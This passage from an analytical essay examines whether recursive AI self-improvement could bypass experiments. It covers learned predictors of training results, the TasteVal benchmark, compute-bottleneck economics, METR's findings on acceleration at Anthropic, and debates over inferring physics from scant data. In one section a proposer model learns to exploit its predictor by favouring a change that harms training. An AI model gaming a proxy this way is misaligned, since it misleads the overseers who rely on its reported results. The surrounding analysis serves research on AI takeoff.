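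Building a predictor can also use up most of the tests it is meant to save. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a coding agent scores proposed edits to its own program before running them. The scoring formula comes from 96 edits the agent ran, which took about two thirds of all its tests, yet the scores' rank correlation with real results was only 0.18 to 0.34. The agents produced this way scored slightly higher than those from the Huxley-Gödel method with the same number of tests, but chance could explain the lead on the benchmark where the paper tests for that.

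### When a system searches for what the predictor likes

Like the learned weather models, these predictors do best on cases that resemble the ones they learned from. An intelligence explosion would involve an intensive search for untried ideas, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, showed how such a search can make a predictor unreliable. They trained a language model, the proposer, to suggest better ways of training other language models. Measuring every suggestion would have been far too expensive. One set-up they describe would require 25,600 training runs and cost over 16 million dollars. Instead, a second language model predicted the effect of each suggestion, using 100 records of real runs, and the proposer learned to make suggestions that the second model predicted would work well.

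Early in training, the predictor ranked pairs of suggestions correctly 72 per cent of the time. After 128 training steps, its accuracy had fallen to 37 per cent, worse than chance, because the proposer had learned to make the kinds of suggestions that the predictor overrated. One was a change to how NanoChat adjusts its weights. The predictor wrongly predicted that this harmful change would help, and its share of the suggestions for NanoChat rose from 30 to 79 per cent.

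In the full method, Lin and colleagues paused the training a few times, ran the suggestions with the highest predictions, and added the results to the predictor's records. The predictor's accuracy then stayed at 61 per cent or above, and the share of the harmful change fell to 8 per cent. When they chose which suggestions to run at random instead, the finished proposer's average gain was about a third smaller.

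The main training run produced about 24,600 suggestions and needed only 200 real experiments, fewer than one for every 100 suggestions. This is good evidence for rhollerith's claim about the *share* of designs that need a test. But without the few tests during training, the predictor would have become worse than useless. A superintelligence would have a better predictor, but it would also search harder for ideas that the predictor gets wrong.

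### Experimental taste

A researcher also has to choose informative experiments and decide what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) calls this skill *experimental taste* and measures it by how much experimental compute someone needs to reach a given result.

Their eight tasks include selecting training data and training small language models. The AI being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one every time, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports the results. Experiments can use the processor for 40 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* on that task is 2.

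Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so about 17 hours of its experiments were worth 40 hours of the expert's. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers differ greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

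Both trends can be real, because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert scores 90 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, while a model scores 100 after 20 hours and 110 after 40. The model's final score is only 10 per cent higher, but its compute multiplier is 2 because it reached 100 points in half the time. The multiplier is a better measure of how quickly AI systems can match experts' results, while the final score better shows how far they can exceed them. Nearly all the official submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, from both models and people, tuned, combined or modified known methods, and none contained a newly invented component.

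The models still relied on trials to achieve this, though they could think for as long as they liked within a five-day limit. When the researchers made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when it would stop a run. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The multiplier also has a ceiling, because even someone who needs no trials has to train the model they submit. If that takes an hour and an expert needs 40 hours, the multiplier can't exceed 40.

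### The noise that remains

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The models had to predict each experiment's score from its description and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. The researchers divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that attempt. Using the previous score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.608.

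Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because training involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights, so the same experiment gives a slightly different score each time. To estimate this *irreducible error*, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each. They calculated that someone who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error at about 0.41.

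The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the models' errors by release date, starting at 0.608 and levelling off at 0.211. On this curve, models will have closed 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The curve assumes that models will eventually reach 0.211, so it can estimate when they will but isn't evidence that they will. The 0.211 figure also leaves out one source of noise, because the second AI may carry out the same description in different ways, so the models' errors may be closer to the real limit than to 0.211.

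Prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier doubled every few months. Most of the recent gain in experimental taste must therefore come from something other than more accurate score predictions.

The noise limits tests as well as predictions. Zhao and colleagues found that the final losses of otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.006. If a change lowers the loss by 0.002, comparing one run with the change to one without would give almost no evidence about whether it helps. Researchers would need about 70 runs of each to distinguish the average difference clearly from the noise. A predictor trained on thousands of past runs could, in principle, be more accurate about such a small change than a single trial.

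Current models aren't that accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's prediction about the frozen network was off by 0.018, while a comparison of one run of each version would typically be off by less than 0.01. Finding out whether a predictor can be trusted on very small effects also requires comparing its predictions with the averages of many real runs.

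## How far a shortage of experimental compute slows self-improvement

AI systems can't yet predict the results of training runs well enough to skip them, and every run needs chips. If AI systems took over all the thinking in AI research while the number of chips stayed the same, they could produce ideas thousands of times faster than today's researchers, but they would have to wait for chips to test them. How much this wait would slow progress is one of the main disputes about the *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms speed up the search for still better ones without new hardware.

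Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out the sceptics' case before answering it. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what works in machine learning, and experiments use compute. Careful planning lets researchers learn more from the same compute, but only up to a limit. Progress then slows, because researchers find the easy ideas first and need more experiments for each later one.

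### Thinking and trial runs as two inputs

Economists make this argument precise with a formula that they normally use for factories and whole economies, the *constant-elasticity production function*:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In a factory, Y is output, K is machinery and L is labour. In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute, and L is the amount of thinking, whether people or AI systems do it. Each is expressed as a multiple of its present value, so K = L = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to thinking. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other.

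Economists often quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses about σ per cent more compute per researcher. The inputs are *complements* if σ is below 1 and *substitutes* if it is above 1.

Take α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, and keep compute at its present level. Then L^ρ is 1/L^0.2, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. With infinite thinking only the compute term is left, and Y = 0.5^(−5) = 32. A thousand times as much thinking makes progress 10 times as fast, a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast, and no amount makes it more than 32 times as fast. The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

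| ρ | σ | Fastest possible pace with present compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | no ceiling |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α). With α = 0.5 and compute held fixed, a hundred times as much thinking makes progress ten times as fast, and more thinking can keep speeding it up without limit. But Y is zero without any compute, so experiments are still necessary. Progress can continue on thinking alone only when ρ is above 0.

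A finite ceiling therefore means that testing stays necessary, but if the ceiling is high, the need for testing may hardly slow progress. With ρ = −0.1, AI systems could in principle make a thousand years of progress at today's pace in one year, while still needing experiments throughout. The formula can't establish that testing is necessary, however, because anyone who chooses a value for ρ has already assumed whether it is.

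The weight α also matters more than Davidson suggests. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 411 when α is 0.3, 32 when α is 0.5, and 6 when α is 0.7.

The research organisation Epoch AI used the formula to argue that a software explosion might soon stall. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch used one from American manufacturing, 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. The other economic estimates Davidson had heard of put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, and the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

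### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, 27 combinations of laboratory and year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. If laboratories responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably easy to exchange. In symbols,

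ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The best fit was σ = 2.58, which makes compute and thinking strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

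The same purchases can support both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and a laboratory buys four times as much compute per researcher. If we measure the quantity of compute, it quadrupled when its price halved, so σ is 2. But suppose the largest models have meanwhile become eight times as big, and an experiment on one needs eight times as much compute. Each of these experiments now costs four times as much, and the laboratory can run half as many per researcher, so σ is 0.5 when we count experiments instead.

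The data don't show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, as a news report had said of OpenAI in 2024. That assumption gives every laboratory the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, so the second estimate contains no information about how many such experiments anyone ran. The first estimate assumes that compute alone is the right input. If that were true, allowing for the size of the largest models should have made no difference, but it made an enormous one. The staff figures also don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and similar sources.

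The answer matters because of the feedback between better algorithms and faster research. In the model Whitfill and Wu use, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ F^λ. F is the research effort given by the production function. It grows with A because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The exponent φ reflects how much harder or easier ideas become to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. An explosion, in the sense of growth that speeds up without limit, requires

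- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1,
- φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1,
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1.

With φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, for example, there is an explosion only if σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires conditions under which a fixed human staff could also set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. Their definition of an explosion is demanding, so progress that falls short of it could still run at hundreds of times its present pace for a while before a high ceiling and harder ideas slowed it down.

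### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries understate the ceiling for AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also put ρ closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful, and Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to do so within days or weeks.

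The factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared a laboratory whose researchers all matched its median employee with one whose researchers all matched its best. Their median guess was that the second would progress six times as fast. At ρ = −0.4, even an infinite number of ordinary researchers couldn't match that speedup.

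Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can object that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt the estimate of σ near zero.

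Researchers can also design more informative experiments, draw conclusions from smaller ones, and stop unpromising ones early. Stopping early saved about two thirds of the computing in some of the training runs described in the previous section. Reducing the computing for every experiment by that much would be like tripling K, which triples the ceiling. Progress may also come from sources that need few large experiments, such as improving the program around a model. Davidson expects AI systems to concentrate on whichever source of progress is least limited by compute.

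He estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds the lower ceilings hard to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited talent, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is an informed guess, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

Within Davidson's range, the value of ρ matters more the further an explosion goes. With a thousand times as much thinking, progress is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. With a hundred thousand times as much, it is 20 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times as fast at ρ = 0. Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines such an explosion as software improvements that, within a year and without more hardware, have the same effect as multiplying training compute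 by at least 100,000.

He mentions an argument that, in principle, there is no ceiling. With unlimited AI researchers, some could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so thinking could always replace chips. He doesn't suggest that this is practical. It also wouldn't make testing obsolete, because the researchers would still be running the network, only much less efficiently than chips would.

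### Experiments on research itself

Some researchers think that models and historical data can add little more to this dispute, and that the best next step is to run experiments on AI research. One could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Random assignment would avoid a problem in the laboratory data, where staff, compute and model size all grew together. TasteVal, the test of experimental taste described earlier, measures something similar, namely how much compute a model needs to match an expert.

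Two other proposals are to test whether algorithms that help in small training runs also help in large ones, and to measure how much apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. If small runs reliably predict large ones, a shortage of compute matters less, but only the few laboratories with the most compute could check this at the frontier. One critic of the proposals would rather study directly what AI systems still lack for real research, such as the ability to learn from few examples.

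### How short one round can get

In later models, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how strong the feedback is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that, with staff and compute fixed, progress accelerates only if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, though they think the figure has been rising. They list experimental compute among the shortages that could weaken the feedback. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves that shortage out of its model, so its results can't be used to dismiss the shortage's effect.

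Most of these models treat improvement as continuous. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, focuses on the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved one. In the earlier example, where each machine thinks twice as fast as the last, a fixed month of testing kept this time from falling towards zero, and so limited how fast the machines could improve.

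Ord proves that, in such a loop, capability can grow beyond every limit by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even squaring a system's capability in every generation isn't enough if each generation takes a month, but adding the same small amount each time is enough if the generations get shorter quickly.

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't necessarily shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ord's analysis includes this limit, which the production function leaves out. An AI system can already rewrite the program around a language model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and replacing current chipmaking technology can take decades.

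He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get much shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because a steady tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress every year. He also thinks even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, however large its budget.

Ord warns against relying on estimates like the 9 and 15 per cent above. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so short-term measurements can't show whether it will. He suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times.

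### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had a small team working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was only 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

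*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

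Anthropic's public statements had been slightly more cautious. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company said AI had made its research considerably faster, but less than twice as fast. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which it defines as a doubling.

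Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if progress has doubled, thinking must have sped up by much more. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling overall progress requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If thinking and experiments are equally important and ρ is 0, the amount of thinking must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

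The same calculation for other values of ρ shows how little a doubling reveals about the ceiling. The table gives the increase in thinking needed for each speed-up in software progress, if α is 0.5, experimental compute keeps to its old trend, and ideas get no harder to find:

| ρ | Ceiling | 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
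| −0.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 14 | 42 |
| −1 | 2 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The measurements are evidence against the lowest ceilings but hardly distinguish between the others. Taking the staff's figure of 12 literally, ρ is about −0.2 and the ceiling is 32 if software is improving three times as fast. If it is improving only 2.5 times as fast, ρ is about −0.45 and the ceiling is about 5. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion without these figures. He thinks the doubling rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists expected, but that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

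The increase in thinking is hard to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his inference depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old.

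The formula also treats all thinking as one quantity, although AI systems are much better at some parts of research than others. METR originally found that the length of task leading models can complete, measured by how long it takes people, was doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a November 2026 update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are worse at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A laboratory with plenty of programming skill and little judgement may use up its compute on experiments that aren't worth running.

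Davidson's inference, like the table, assumes that the growth of compute has not accelerated along with thinking. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this, because a company whose researchers become more productive with AI has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is thinking and K is experimental compute. When both inputs double, progress doubles, and thinking accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent reduces AI's contribution through thinking to 44 per cent. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain the acceleration, but experimental compute could still be a cause.

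The 44 per cent is too low if additional compute becomes more expensive as Anthropic buys more of it, because the company would then have added less compute. But the general point has support from inside Anthropic. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes a researcher there who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. If Tadepalli is right, part of the acceleration came from running more experiments, and making thinking easier has so far increased the demand for tests.

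Figures for Anthropic's experimental compute before and after October 2025 would do much to settle this disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. A single snapshot can't show whether experimental compute grew faster once AI had taken over more of the thinking.

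## How much can be inferred from observations already made

A shortage of experimental compute slows only the experiments that run on computers. Premise 5 extends rhollerith's claim to physical designs. Nobody can deduce how a new alloy or drug will behave without some facts about the physical world. Those facts have to come from observations, but the observations may already have been made. If a superintelligence could infer most of what it wanted to know from existing observations, it could skip most physical experiments.

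### A message in the stars

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a story about how far such inference might go. In a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars begin to flicker, about one a second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people record the changes as binary digits. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when they have 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. The bits form groups of 32, and the groups form rows of 512 in which neighbouring groups resemble each other. People conclude that the message is probably a picture, and after years of work they have a theory of the five-dimensional space it shows. More pictures arrive, one every ten years, and from these they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Eventually they outwit the senders, who think slowly and are not very intelligent.

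Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. Readers have argued ever since about his further claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915, matter curves space and time, and gravity is an effect of that curvature. Yudkowsky allowed that the machine might still prefer Newton's theory.

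Observation plays a larger role in the story than the moral suggests. After ten years of thought, a planet full of geniuses still had two theories of the first picture, the five-dimensional space and a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second picture decided between them. After the third picture, people had to make a major revision to the laws of motion. They also tested their theories by showing the first 32 rows of a picture to students who had never seen the rest and checking how well the students' models predicted the other 224. They ran no experiments on the senders' universe, but they needed the new pictures.

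### How much one bit can tell

Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose each hypothesis definitely predicts either a 1 or a 0, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a total probability of p. If a 1 arrives, it eliminates the others, which is a share of 1 − p. If a 0 arrives, it eliminates a share of p. The average share eliminated is

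p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is ½, and then equals ½. A surprising bit can eliminate far more than half, but surprising bits are rare.

So n bits can distinguish at most 2^n equally likely hypotheses. Twenty bits can single out one hypothesis among about a million. The first picture in the story could in principle single out one among 2^4,194,304, a number with more than a million digits.

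The ideal Yudkowsky had in mind is *Solomonoff induction*, which gives shorter programs more weight and predicts from those that fit the data. AIXI, the starting point of Cannell's argument, uses this method. By this standard, identifying the laws of physics takes little data. Suppose that a program for general relativity takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. It starts with a weight of 2^−8,000, so roughly 8,000 bits of the right kind of data could lift it above its rivals. A single uncompressed 640 × 480 webcam frame, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits.

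But most of those bits may be redundant or irrelevant. Yudkowsky himself noted that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Data change the ratio between the probabilities of two theories only when one theory predicted the data better. If both predict exactly the same frames, a thousand more frames won't change the ratio.

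Solomonoff induction reduces the need for observations by using unlimited simulation. Taken literally, it runs every possible program, including, as Yudkowsky pointed out, programs that contain every sentient being a computer could simulate. No real machine can do this, but any machine that tried to learn more from less data would face a milder version of the same trade-off. The obsolescence claim is that both experiments and simulations will become rare, but a reasoner that runs fewer experiments may well need more simulations. Yudkowsky was willing to bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would not come close to using its data efficiently.

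### Three frames of a falling apple

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim and first conceded that a few images can reveal a lot. The first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two images, points near its middle shift further than points near its edge, so the machine could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third image can show that the apple is accelerating.

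After that, each frame adds less information, and once the machine is confident that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first frame adds hardly any. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on shows no more of the scene than a small one.

Many laws also fit the observation that an apple accelerates steadily. The camera could be in a spaceship with its engines running, the ground could exert the same pull on everything, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's law, by which all masses attract one another, fits too, but the machine would have to suppose that there is an unseen body about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away.

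Even a machine that assumed this couldn't tell how the attraction depends on distance. Near the ground, gravity grows by only about three parts in ten million for every metre an object descends, so an apple that falls one metre travels about 50 nanometres further than it would under constant acceleration. A pixel in a webcam image of the whole fall covers about 2 millimetres, 40,000 times that distance.

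Titotal's main example is a video of two apples falling side by side. They don't visibly approach each other, which, if anything, is evidence against the idea that masses attract. If each apple weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

F = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple moves ½ × 2.7 × 10^−11 × 10² metres, or about 1.3 nanometres. The post omits the division by mass, so its figure of 0.1 nanometres is about ten times too small. With nothing else acting on them, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days the post gives.

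The corrections don't change the conclusion, because 1.3 nanometres is still only about a millionth of a pixel, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times the force of the apples' attraction. Yudkowsky's three frames also cover far too little time. At 30 frames a second they span a fifteenth of a second, and in that time the attraction moves the apples less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

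Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room in 1798, using heavy lead balls, a finely suspended rod that turned very slightly, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. This is titotal's strongest point, because the apparatus kept larger forces from hiding the attraction, and nobody sets up such conditions by accident. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are even harder to observe, and a webcam pointed at an apple would not show them. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, which is roughly a hundredth of a degree, and starlight that grazes the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

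The two writers were partly arguing about different claims. Titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would give the machine good reason to believe Newton's law, and some reason to believe Einstein's. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be "under direct consideration". That is much easier to achieve, since a machine that listed every short mathematical theory would include general relativity before it saw any apple. But the list would have something like 2^8,000 entries, so nobody could use it to design anything. To skip an experiment, a superintelligence needs grounds for believing one theory rather than another, which the frames of the apple don't provide.

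### Light, chemistry and short programs

Some commenters thought titotal had pictured the superintelligence as a clever physics student and had overlooked most of what a photograph contains. An apple's skin has highlights and shadows, and drops of water on it bend the light. A machine might use these to work out how light behaves, then find Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and then derive relativity from those equations. This is a good suggestion because it roughly follows Einstein's route and doesn't require the camera to detect any attraction between apples. However, a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel instead of a full spectrum. The numbers give the strength of the light behind a red, a green and a blue filter, and the machine doesn't know what the filters let through.

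Another argument is that the apple's existence is itself evidence about physics. If Newton's mechanics were the whole of physics, matter would probably not support the chemistry of life, so there would be no apples and nobody to build a webcam. Titotal anticipated this argument by using computer graphics for both pictures in the post, an apple and a field of grass. The software that drew them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. The argument is stronger if the machine has other reasons to think its camera is real. Even then, it would have to work out which possible laws of physics allow apples to grow, and it's hard to see how anyone could do that without simulation on an enormous scale.

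When several theories fit the data equally well, a reasoner has to choose between them by simplicity. One commenter suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind familiar with curved geometry. Its equations are very hard to solve but short to state, and Solomonoff induction weighs theories only by their length. Titotal replied that a constant downward force is simpler than either theory and fits a falling apple just as well, but agreed that general relativity was arguably the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electricity. Far fewer theories fit many kinds of observation at once than fit a falling apple alone.

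A program that reproduces the video must also specify a planet, an apple, a camera and where the camera points. These details may take up much more of the program than the laws of physics. Solomonoff induction favours the shortest program overall, so it might select clumsier laws that are easier to connect to the pixels. Another commenter thought a megabyte would be enough for all these details, and nobody in the discussion had a way to settle the matter.

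The commenter who had defended the simplicity of general relativity chose not to defend the three-frame claim, saying that nothing important depended on it. That is reasonable, and titotal also accepted that no real superintelligence would have so little data. It would start with the world's libraries, telescope archives and laboratory records, including the results of Cavendish's experiment and many others designed to isolate one effect at a time.

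### What better reasoning can add

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asked how far a machine could improve its predictions by modifying only itself. He described prediction by Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

The left side is the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing the data D. It equals the *prior*, P(H), which is the probability of H before seeing the data, multiplied by the probability of D if H is true and divided by the overall probability of D.

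A machine can become a better predictor in four ways. It can apply the rule more accurately, but only until it makes no errors. It can work faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could have a better prior, but Benthall thought no amount of intelligence could supply one, because the prior is by definition whatever the machine believed before it learned anything. Finally, it can get better data, which has no fixed limit but has to come from the outside world. He concluded that self-modification alone is very unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion.

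The available data limit what even a perfect reasoner can infer. If it knows only that a bent coin landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, it can be about 95 per cent sure that the true chance of heads lies between 40 and 60 per cent. Thinking for longer about the same tosses won't narrow that range. To halve it, the reasoner needs about 400 tosses in total, or some other kind of data, such as a careful measurement of the coin's shape.

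The weakness of Benthall's argument is that a limit may be very far off. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2008, when he remarked that a supernova's power is also bounded, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it. Benthall acknowledged that his case was not decisive.

Benthall's treatment of the prior also fits real reasoners badly. An ideal Bayesian has every hypothesis available from the start, whereas scientists and computers have not considered most of them. Someone who thinks of a better hypothesis can improve their predictions a great deal without new data. Benthall's scheme counts this as more accurate computation, and nobody knows how much predictions from existing observations could still improve this way.

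### Asking old books for new physics

General relativity is a good example of progress without much new data. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that observations gave little reason to doubt Newton's theory when Einstein set out to replace it. Experimenters had confirmed to one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Einstein was troubled by a conflict between theories, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance while electromagnetism works through fields. He was also struck by the thought that acceleration feels just like gravity.

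Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, and might have preferred to add the hypothetical planet Vulcan. He thinks language models could find the conflict between the theories, and could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but he holds that they are structurally incapable of inventing those assumptions. He offers no experiment to show this. Developers can also reward a model for things other than predicting data, such as resolving a contradiction.

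The history is more encouraging for the obsolescence claim than Zahavy's conclusion is. Einstein reached general relativity by reasoning from the observations available in 1915, so those observations were sufficient. However, like Cavendish's, they came from instruments that people had built for the purpose, including the apparatus with which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light.

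In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911, to see whether it would discover general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed a general version and called success a strong signal of superintelligence. In the version published in May 2026, a committee chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge that preceded it. The AI learns only from that collection and passes if it produces a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

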